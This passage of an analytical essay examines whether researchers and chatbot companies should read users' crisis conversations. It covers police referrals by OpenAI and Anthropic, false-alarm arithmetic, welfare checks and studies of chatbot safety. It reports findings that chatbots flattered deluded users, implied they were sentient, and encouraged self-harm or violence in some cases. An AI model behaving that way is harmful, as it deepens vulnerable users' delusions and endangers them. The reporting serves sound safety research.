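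David Buchanan, a professor of community health education, thinks the duty to act should depend on how much the researcher knows. In Relias Media's *When to inform about subjects' threats is unclear*, he describes surveying teenagers about risky things they might do while he was working on his doctorate. One respondent crossed out an item and wrote "commit suicide". Buchanan consulted a school counselor, who shrugged and asked what he thought. He argues that someone who collects a questionnaire can't judge how serious such a statement is, but someone who has interviewed a participant in depth might. If researchers are likely to learn enough to predict harm with better than even odds, he wants the ethics board to make them say in the consent form when they would act.

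Chat logs are hard to place on his scale. A researcher who reads months of someone's messages may know more about their state of mind than their therapist does, but can't ask follow-up questions. The researcher doesn't know whether the person got help the next morning, or whether a plan described in the messages was part of a short story.

Researchers who study suicide directly usually settle these matters before they start. They decide which answers count as danger, ask follow-up questions when someone gives one, and arrange for a clinician to assess that person quickly. They also collect a phone number and a location so they can send help. Under the protocol for the randomized trial *Psychological therapy for the prevention of suicide in prison*, participants receive an information sheet stating that researchers may have to disclose concerns about a participant's safety or anyone else's.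 The researchers receive clinical supervision every two weeks and can talk to a senior colleague in between.

Support like this also protects the researchers. *Once a clinician, always a clinician*, a review of the experiences of clinicians who do research, describes how distressing it can be to hear about suicidal thoughts in a role that isn't supposed to include treatment. One researcher felt that a participant was almost appealing for help, and decided to tell a nurse. A graduate student who reads crisis conversations at home may feel the same distress without having anyone like that nurse to tell.

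Researchers who ask people to donate their logs can take most of these precautions. They can ask for an emergency contact, explain the limits of confidentiality, and check how donors are doing before anyone reads the logs. Researchers who study stored logs can do almost none of this, because the users don't know the study exists.

### Live conversations and old logs

How soon someone reads a message matters more than their job title. A company that scans messages as they arrive may be able to help the woman that night, but a researcher who reads her message a year later is too late to affect the crisis it describes. When a federal judge upheld the order to give the New York Times 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the newest were already more than a year old.

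However, an old log can still describe a current danger. Researchers who interview adults about childhood abuse have the same problem. *Disclosure of non-recent (historic) childhood sexual abuse* recommends that they generally leave the decision to report to the participant, because taking it away can be especially damaging. But if the alleged abuser may still be a risk to children or other vulnerable people, the researchers should first describe the situation anonymously to social services or the police and ask how serious it is.

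The same approach would work for chat logs. If a user wrote two years ago about wanting to die, and nothing suggests that anyone is in danger now, a researcher has little reason to break confidentiality. The researcher has more reason to do so if the user wrote two years ago that someone was hurting a child, because the child may still live in the same house.

Researchers also have to decide whether to search for people in danger. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about genetic data, namely whether a scientist studying one disease should also check the same samples for signs of another. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* discusses the view that researchers owe participants help with problems that come to light during the study, but do not have to search for more. The paper argues that researchers sometimes do have to search,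 because of a duty of easy rescue. This duty says roughly that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice.

Software can search 100,000 recent conversations for signs of suicidal intent at little cost. Identifying the users it flags, checking each case and getting help to the right address is expensive, and mistakes can hurt people. So the duty of easy rescue gives a company monitoring live conversations a fairly strong reason to search, but an outside researcher with old, anonymous logs has only a weak one.

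### When nobody can find her

De-identification keeps a curious reader from finding the woman, but it also stops a reader who wants to help her. Suppose a university researcher opens a recent transcript and finds her message. The company has removed her name and town and replaced the date with the year. The researcher can't call her brother or send an ambulance, and may not know whether she wrote the message last week or last winter.

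Trying to find her could break the rules of the study. A researcher who relies on the Common Rule's exemption for recording information without identifiers must not contact people or re-identify them. Data-sharing agreements often contain a similar promise. These rules protect people like her from being exposed, and they make no obvious exception for when a researcher thinks the person is about to die.

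One solution is to use coded data. A researcher who is worried about a user sends the transcript's code to the company's safety team, which holds the key and can look up the account without telling the researcher who the user is. But this requires the company to keep a link between the user's name and a very personal conversation, and a hacker or a court could obtain that link too. If the company has already separated the conversation from the account, as OpenAI does with some training data, the safety team can't use the code to find the user.

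A time limit would ease the conflict. The chance of helping someone through a crisis falls quickly in the days after they write about it, while the harm from exposing their message can last for years. A company could keep the key for a month and then destroy it. Or it could give researchers only conversations that are several months old, after its own staff have had a chance to deal with any emergencies, and tell the researchers plainly that they can't rescue anyone. The second arrangement is easier to run and gives researchers a more accurate idea of what they can do, but only if the company really is checking live conversations.

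### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. It was not reporting self-harm cases, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". This policy resembled the law for therapists, under which danger to others is a stronger reason to break confidentiality than danger to the client.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a Canadian user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees looked at the posts, according to Van Dort. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. According to police allegations reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler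 Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, before taking her own life.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26. By then the company had loosened its criteria and would consider a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who return. In April, Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

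Detection worked in the Tumbler Ridge case, at least for the user's first account. Software found the account and people read its conversations, but judging what they meant was difficult. After OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer see what the user did next. Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether the company should have called the police, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the similar accounts its reviewers saw that month belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A looser rule for calling the police would have sent them to some of those people as well.

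Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in deaths and injuries, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Such lawsuits could lead a court to decide whether a chatbot company has any legal duty to the people its users threaten.

In its April 2026 account of its policies, OpenAI still mentioned the police only in connection with harm to others. The following month, it introduced Trusted Contact for adults who are a danger to themselves. The user names a friend or relative, who must accept within a week. If reviewers confirm a serious concern, that person receives a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes nothing from the conversation. ChatGPT tells the user beforehand that it may notify the contact, and OpenAI aims to complete the human review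 within an hour.

The table sets out who may hear about a dangerous conversation on ChatGPT, besides the company's reviewers.

| | Adult | Teenager whose account is linked to a parent's |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the user | The Trusted Contact, if the user has named one | Parents, if there are signs of acute distress |
| Danger to other people | The police, if the risk is imminent and credible | The police on the same terms, and parents if OpenAI deactivates the account over violence |

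The policy for teenagers may go further. Altman wrote in September 2025 that if OpenAI could not reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. If the 24-year-old woman didn't choose a Trusted Contact before that night, ChatGPT will give her a helpline number and encourage her to call someone, but under the published policy nobody else will be told.

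On October 30, 2026, in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, so this is roughly one referral for every six million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The company also did not say how often the police found no danger, which would show whether its criteria are too loose. OpenAI plans to publish a fuller report in early 2027.

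Governments ask OpenAI for emergency help less often than OpenAI contacts them. The company received 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months it received ten and disclosed data in response to one, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The decision to involve the police therefore usually starts with a private company's software and staff.

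According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this happened repeatedly. Ending the chat may stop the chatbot from making things worse, but it also ends the one conversation in which the person was talking about violence, and perhaps the company's best chance of noticing a change in them.

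Rijo describes one of OpenAI's examples of a useful referral, the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, suggested the idea or treated the exchange as fiction.

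Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude about a plan to shoot up a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company alerted the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a "diary". People usually make threats to frighten someone, and she may not have known that anyone would read hers. But the officers could not have known whether she meant it, and after Tumbler Ridge few companies would want to risk leaving a threat unreported.

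### How many alarms would be right

Suppose OpenAI did send help to suicidal users. Assume that 1,500 of a million ChatGPT users in one week (0.15%) are in real danger. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of those in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
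| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

The share of flagged users who are in danger is:

(0.90 × 0.0015) ÷ (0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.119

So about 12% of the alarms would be right, and 88% would concern people who were in no danger.

Human review would reduce false alarms, but it would also dismiss some people in danger. If reviewers correctly kept 90% of the true cases and dismissed 90% of the false ones, they would pass on 1,215 people in danger and about 999 who were fine. That would make 55% of the alarms correct, but the detector and reviewers together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people in danger. Reviewers would also have to read many people's private conversations. With the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, the detector would flag about nine million people a week. If each reviewer assessed 500 people a week, OpenAI would need about 18,000 reviewers.

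These figures overstate how well the detector finds people in immediate danger, because they count everyone with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as being in such danger. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If the rate is the same among ChatGPT's users, about three of the million would die by suicide in a given week. Even if the detector flagged all three, they would be among 11,335 people flagged. Many of the others would still need help, but very few would need emergency services sent to their home.

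How much false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to them. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it, most of them will ignore it. Messaging a friend of each person would cause embarrassment and some arguments, and might end a few friendships. Sending police to all their homes would be indefensible. A company can therefore justify using a sensitive detector to decide when to show a helpline number, but it needs much stronger evidence before it involves another person, and stronger evidence still before it calls the police.

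### What happens when the police arrive

In a welfare check, police officers or other responders visit someone to find out whether they are safe. The best argument for welfare checks is that many people who survive a suicidal crisis do not go on to die by suicide. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom police officers and others had physically stopped from taking their lives at a well-known site in California. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. But those responders could see that an attempt was about to happen. A chat message is far weaker evidence, and whoever reads it may not know where the person is.

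Facebook began using software to look for posts about suicide, which is closer to what a chatbot company might do. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people worldwide in a year. Facebook did not publish what happened to those people, so the number does not show how many lives the visits saved or how many visits were unnecessary.

A welfare check can also go badly wrong. The *Washington Post*, which began counting fatal police shootings in the United States in 2015, found that about one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. Many of those encounters were not welfare checks, and most welfare checks end without violence. Still, sending an armed officer to someone who is terrified, delusional or hoping to die is dangerous. OpenAI has pointed out the risk that police will turn up to investigate people who have done nothing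 illegal, and Van Dort adds that their presence may startle someone and lead to serious harm.

A police visit may end with the person in a hospital. In a 2025 study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy examined people whom some doctors would have hospitalized against their will and others would have released. For these borderline cases, hospitalization roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The finding does not apply to people in such obvious danger that the doctors would have agreed. But if a chatbot company sent the police to doubtful cases, the people it added would mostly be borderline ones.

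Crisis lines offer a more careful model. The 988 lifeline in the United States says that fewer than 2% of its contacts involve emergency services. In a 2016 study of lifeline calls from people at imminent risk, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that counselors got callers to cooperate in keeping themselves safe on about three-quarters of the calls, and sent help without the caller's cooperation on about a quarter. A counselor can spend an hour finding out what a caller intends before deciding what to do, while a company reviewer has only a transcript and cannot ask the user questions.

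No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of welfare checks with a phone call, a visit from a mental health team or a message to a friend. Given what is known, a chatbot company should first try to connect a suicidal user with a trained counselor, and call the police only when someone has described an attempt that is under way or about to begin.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told her family that she was anxious, sleeping badly and, later, depressed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that months after her death, her best friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had set up as a therapist named Harry. She had told it that she was suicidal, which her parents, her friend and her human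 therapist had not known.

Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asked in a 2025 essay for the *New York Times* whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. ChatGPT did recommend the 988 lifeline, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person who can assess the risk and get them to care. Rottenberg had parents and a close friend who would have come at once if they had known. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

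The counterargument is that people might not confide in a chatbot that could report them. Rottenberg was seeing a therapist who could have acted on what she said, but she did not tell the therapist what she told ChatGPT. Reiley has acknowledged that her daughter may have kept her darkest thoughts from the therapist because talking to a machine had fewer consequences. If confiding in ChatGPT had carried the same consequences, Rottenberg might have told nobody, or switched to a chatbot whose maker promised not to report users.

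Nobody knows how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if what they said could trigger an alert. After *Tarasoff*, therapists predicted that patients would stop confiding in them, which turned out to be too pessimistic. In *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, clinicians who had issued warnings reported that the effect on therapy was usually minimal or even positive. But this evidence comes from clinicians rather than their patients, and it leaves out anyone who had decided to say nothing. A therapist can also explain the warning and repair the relationship the following week, whereas a chatbot user can close the app and open another. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with the most severe conditions were the least willing to let a chatbot escalate a crisis, so the users an alert is meant to save may be the most likely to leave.

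The risk of silence is smaller if the user controls the alert. During the conversation, a chatbot can ask whether she would like it to message her brother, and help her write the message. If she says no, it can ask again later. Nepal and colleagues found that some models stop suggesting help after the first refusal. A company can also let people choose a contact in advance, as OpenAI now does. OpenAI introduced that feature 15 months after Rottenberg's death, and someone hiding her state of mind from everyone she loves may never open the settings to name one of them. OpenAI would probably reach more such people if it asked every adult to name a contact when they opened an account, because most would do that long before they had anything to hide.

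## What real conversations have taught, and what other sources can show

Reading crisis conversations puts the people who wrote them at some risk, even if nobody learns anything. The practice is easier to defend if it has made chatbots safer and if researchers could not have learned the same things from volunteers, medical records or invented users. Most of the published evidence of safety gains comes from OpenAI.

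### What OpenAI measured

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced undesired responses in conversations with real users, compared with the August version. The estimated reduction was 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in conversations involving emotional reliance, in which a user seems to be replacing other people with the chatbot.

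Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 responses to compare the new model with older ones. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on severe symptoms, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. These reductions are smaller than those in the first set, but they have a different baseline and concern conversations that OpenAI considered especially challenging.

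OpenAI used real conversations to find problems and checked live traffic again after the update. It also built a set of long test conversations from real-world scenarios that were likely to go wrong. But clinicians contributed ideal responses to sample prompts, which required no user data, and OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from each source.

OpenAI wrote the standard for a good response and measured its own model against it. It published the percentage by which failures in live traffic fell, but not how common they had been. A 65% reduction would leave 7% of replies to suicidal users unsatisfactory if the August rate was 20%, but 0.7% if it was 2%. If 1.2 million users a week each received one such reply, that would mean either 84,000 or 8,400 bad replies a week. OpenAI was also adding other safeguards at the time, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement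 in replies about suicide.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if half the responses were bad. Disagreement among raters at this level usually obscures a difference between two models rather than creating one, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These figures don't measure what happened to users. A reply can meet every part of OpenAI's standard and still fail to persuade the woman to call anyone. OpenAI has not reported whether fewer people hurt themselves after the update, and it would have trouble finding out.

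The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that in the one outside check so far, an MIT lab found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The lab could use imitated conversations to confirm that the model had improved, but not to confirm the 65%, which depends on OpenAI's own traffic.

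In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become better at noticing danger that builds up over time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures come from internal tests designed to resemble high-risk situations, and OpenAI again gave no starting rates. OpenAI has therefore shown that the method works on test cases, but not yet that real users get safer answers.

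### The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

OpenAI's earlier research with MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined an analysis of real conversations with an experiment. The team used software to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. The software recorded only which signs it found, and the team linked those labels to accounts so that it could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

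Most of these users rarely or never showed most of the signs. Among the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group, and a small study of volunteers might have included none of them.

In a separate set of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the signs of emotional behavior appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users behaved more emotionally. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so a company that relied on its logs alone could have spent months fixing the wrong feature.

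Of the experiment's 2,539 recruits, 981 completed it. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the full report on the trial, describes the team's standardized measures of outcomes such as problematic use, which a company cannot determine from a chat log. By the end, participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT socialized less and depended on it more. The trial could not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

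Phang and colleagues thought that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. They conceded that the privacy protections on the live data limited what they could learn from it. With the trial participants' consent, they could analyze conversations closely and compare them with what participants said about their own lives.

### Nineteen people's logs

Researchers outside the companies usually have to ask users for their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had caused them psychological harm. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

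The team's university ethics board approved the study. From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey in which volunteers could describe their experience and upload their logs, and every question was optional. They advertised through social media, public announcements and word of mouth, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With each person's consent, the project had identifiers removed from these logs before the researchers saw them. The team de-identified all the logs before analyzing them and will not release them in full.

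The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. They had a language model apply the labels to every message. In a check of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. For the two most serious labels, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed that 69 of 81 messages expressed suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 expressed violent thoughts. The model alone would have overstated the number of messages expressing violent thoughts by more than 60%, so the researchers had to read the flagged messages to get a usable count.

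The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages and implied they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average.

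When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in about two-thirds of cases. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts. The figure is a third of cases in the introduction and 33.3% in the relevant chart's caption, but 17% in the main text of the results. The caption also gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which chatbots *discouraged* violence, so the 17% is probably that figure, rounded and mislabeled. A third is more likely to be correct, but only the research team can confirm it.

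In chat logs from people whose experiences with chatbots had gone badly wrong, only about one message in 5,700 contained a confirmed suicidal thought. A detector for suicidal statements alone would have missed most of the trouble, which built up through praise, affection and shared fantasy. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, similarly argues that risk tends to develop over days or weeks rather than at a single tipping point. Long logs from real users are good evidence of how that happens.

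The chat logs are poor evidence of why users develop delusions. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily but stayed well, and who may receive as much flattery. Four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as the default, and the logs came without diagnoses or medical outcomes. Because a public appeal for volunteers reaches so few people, the team asks companies to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

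### A larger group of donors

A later study had the comparison group that the 19 logs lacked. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. An ethics board approved the study, and participants gave informed consent to share their histories and answered a questionnaire about recent depression symptoms.

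The 195 people with moderate or worse symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations that the team checked for it, compared with 5.3% for everyone else. They also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Yet ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups, in 16.9% and 16.0% of the health conversations examined. The researchers obtained this useful safety finding using only the histories of people who had agreed.

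Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether software could identify people with these symptoms from their language. Of the people it flagged, 34% had the symptoms, compared with about 25% of all participants. The researchers conclude that this is too weak to justify screening people through their private chats.

The questionnaire, the widely used PHQ-8, has no question about suicidal thoughts, so the study provides little evidence about the most dangerous conversations. It also covers only the previous two weeks, while some of the chat histories went back many months. The participants came from an online research panel, and people willing to share their whole chat history with strangers may have less to hide than most.

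### Psychiatric records and public datasets

Psychiatric records, unlike chat logs, include a clinician's view of how the patient was doing. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched patients' notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatJPT". The records covered roughly 54,000 patients, according to Futurism, and PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes about 126 people. Two of the researchers read those notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 cases.

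The method protected most patients' privacy, since software did the searching and the researchers read only 181 notes. But the 38 patients found among 54,000, or about one in 1,400, don't give a rate of harm, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned it and the clinician thought it worth writing down. The woman's late-night conversation would appear in such records only if she was already a patient and told someone about it. Aarhus University's *New research* says notes describing possible harm have clearly increased over time, which could mean more harm, more chatbot use or more clinicians asking about chatbots. A short note is also unlikely to record what the chatbot said, so a company could not use it to work out what to fix.

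Public datasets contain the chatbot's exact words, and anyone can check the analysis. WildChat, one of the best known, holds about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. McBain, Zhang and colleagues analyzed a public collection containing about 1,300 conversations in which real people sought help with a psychological problem, enough to study how they ask for it. People who have just agreed to publication will probably confide less than people who believe their chats are private, so these collections likely understate how common crises are. A fixed collection also can't show how next year's model will respond.

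### Standard test questions

Testers can study a chatbot without any user's data by asking it the same questions many times. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. The team asked every question 100 times through each chatbot's public website and 100 times through the programming interface that other companies use to build apps, for 30,000 responses in total.

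For the riskiest questions, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the programming interface but only 4.6% through the public websites. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from safeguards the company adds to its own product. A teenager who confides in a game character built on the same model may not have those safeguards. A simple test revealed this difference, which a company studying only conversations in its own app would have missed.

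But the team tested only single questions in English, so the results don't show what happens after the first reply, where Nepal and colleagues found large differences between chatbots. A direct answer also isn't always bad, since someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts should get one, ideally with a helpline number.

### Simulated users

Simulated users can keep a conversation going. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people of different ages, each either thinking about suicide or planning it. Most of the team worked for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, using six products, and had another model count the chatbots' harmful behaviors.

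The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest averages, at 2.1 and 1.4. Recognizing that a user is suicidal evidently does not ensure a safe response. Grok 4.3 recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations but still produced at least five harmful behaviors in 82.5%.

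The regulator's team used the same public versions as customers and did not need any company's permission. This is a great advantage in studying companion apps, whose makers may be reluctant to let outsiders study their users. Liao and colleagues still say that transcripts from real crisis services would complement their findings, because simulated people only approximate real ones.

How closely simulated users resemble real ones depends on who judges them and by what standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians gave simulated suicidal users a median score of 3 out of 5 for how realistically they communicated. The clinicians' ratings of a user's suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time. A newer simulator scored higher in *SimAI* (2026), where 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated their authenticity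 4.60 out of 5 on average. But those interviews were styled like therapy sessions. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for chatbots, warns that people talk to chatbots much more directly than to therapists, so a simulated patient who seems realistic in a therapy session may not resemble a real chatbot user. It adds that simulated users might simply reinforce harmful stereotypes.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) divides realism into eight features, including the emotions users express, what they reveal about themselves, how much they write and the mistakes they make. To check whether simulated users match real ones on these features, researchers need some real conversations for comparison. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of people whose chats researchers read, but probably not to zero.

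Replaying old transcripts is a compromise between invented and live conversations. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, chose this method to avoid harming real participants. They took counseling sessions that clients had agreed to make public and had a language model write the counselor's next reply at various points. Three psychologists reviewed 27 of these sessions. Seven trained peer counselors also held 110 sessions with chatbots. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, including poor handling of suicidal feelings. However, the client in an old transcript was answering a human and cannot react to the model's reply, so a replay can show a bad reply but not the harm that follows. The models tested were also several generations old.

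### Tests and real conversations with the same chatbot

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of simulated and real crisis conversations under the same conditions. The closest is a study of Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran four published safety tests on it and then examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had opted in to sharing data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

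On two of the four tests, Ash and the general-purpose models all scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. But on another test, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time overall, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models.

The team first used a language model to search the real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and it flagged 800. Clinicians read the 344 of these that Ash's own safety detector had not flagged, and found real signs of risk in 80. In 77 of the 80, Ash had still offered crisis resources because the chatbot itself, which is separate from the detector, had detected the risk. In the other three, which involved self-harm, the users received no crisis resources.

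The real conversations also contained cases that a test designer might not invent. One user had explained to Ash a private code in which shapes and colors stood for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the detector missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered help.

Clinicians read another 600 conversations, chosen at random, to look for cases that the software had missed. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash fails in at most about 0.5% of conversations, but that is a share of all conversations, and nearly all of the 600 involved no danger. Among people at risk, six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%. The other 77 cases make such a high rate unlikely, but they came from conversations that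 software had already flagged.

The study can't show whether tests predict real-world safety, because it tested the model alone and then examined the complete product, including its detector and warning banners. Users who opted in may also differ from those who did not. The study's best lesson is that a company can ask for permission, have software search a sample, and limit human reading to fewer than 1,000 of 20,000 conversations, and still find failures that its detector missed.

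### Questions that only live traffic can answer

The table matches the main safety questions to the sources best able to answer them.

| Question | Best source | Why other sources fall short |
|---|---|---|
| How common is a failure among users? | Live traffic | Donors and patients aren't typical users, and testers decide how many crises to invent |
| Did a fix work in everyday use? | Live traffic from before and after | Tests cover only the situations their designers chose |
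| Which of two chatbots handles the same crisis better? | Simulated users or standard questions | Different products attract different people |
| How does a conversation go wrong over months? | Donated logs | Most tests are too short, and medical notes leave out the chatbot's words |
| Does a feature change how people feel? | A randomized trial | People who choose the feature may already differ from those who don't |
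| Why did someone turn to a chatbot? | Surveys and interviews | Many users never explain this in the chat |

Surveys can also correct assumptions about what makes a chatbot safer. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with recent mental health problems preferred honesty to warmth in a chatbot. A company that studied only which replies kept people talking could easily conclude that people prefer warmth to honesty.

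The first two questions in the table do require live traffic, but people may not have to read much of it. Suppose 10% of replies to suicidal users are unsatisfactory and a fix reduces this to 3.5%. To have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, a company would need to examine about 230 crisis conversations from before the fix and 230 from after. Very rare failures take much more reading. If a chatbot does something disastrous in one crisis conversation in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 crisis conversations to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case.

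A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if the mix of users changes in the meantime, as it may when a product is growing quickly. A company could avoid this by giving the fix to a random half of users first. But that would be an experiment on people in crisis and would raise the same questions about consent and ethics review as Koko's did.

Finding the cases that software misses is harder still. Ash is a mental health product, so about one in 100 of the conversations that clinicians read at random involved suicide risk or self-harm. Such conversations are much rarer on ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have to read far more conversations to find out what its detectors miss, or use a second, more sensitive detector to choose which ones to read, as the Ash team did.

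Even complete access to live traffic would not show what happened to the woman after she closed the app. If she never wrote again, she might have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. To find out, researchers would have to contact her or link her account to medical or death records, and either step would reveal more about her than the conversation did.

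## The case for and against routine access

Researchers can answer some safety questions only by studying live conversations, but that does not settle whether they may do so without asking users. Routine access is standing permission for researchers or reviewers to study users' conversations without asking each user or justifying each study. Some people think users owe this access to one another because it could save lives. Others think it wrongs users even if no harm follows. A middle position is to open conversations to particular studies, on conditions that a company cannot waive for itself.

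### Access as something users owe one another

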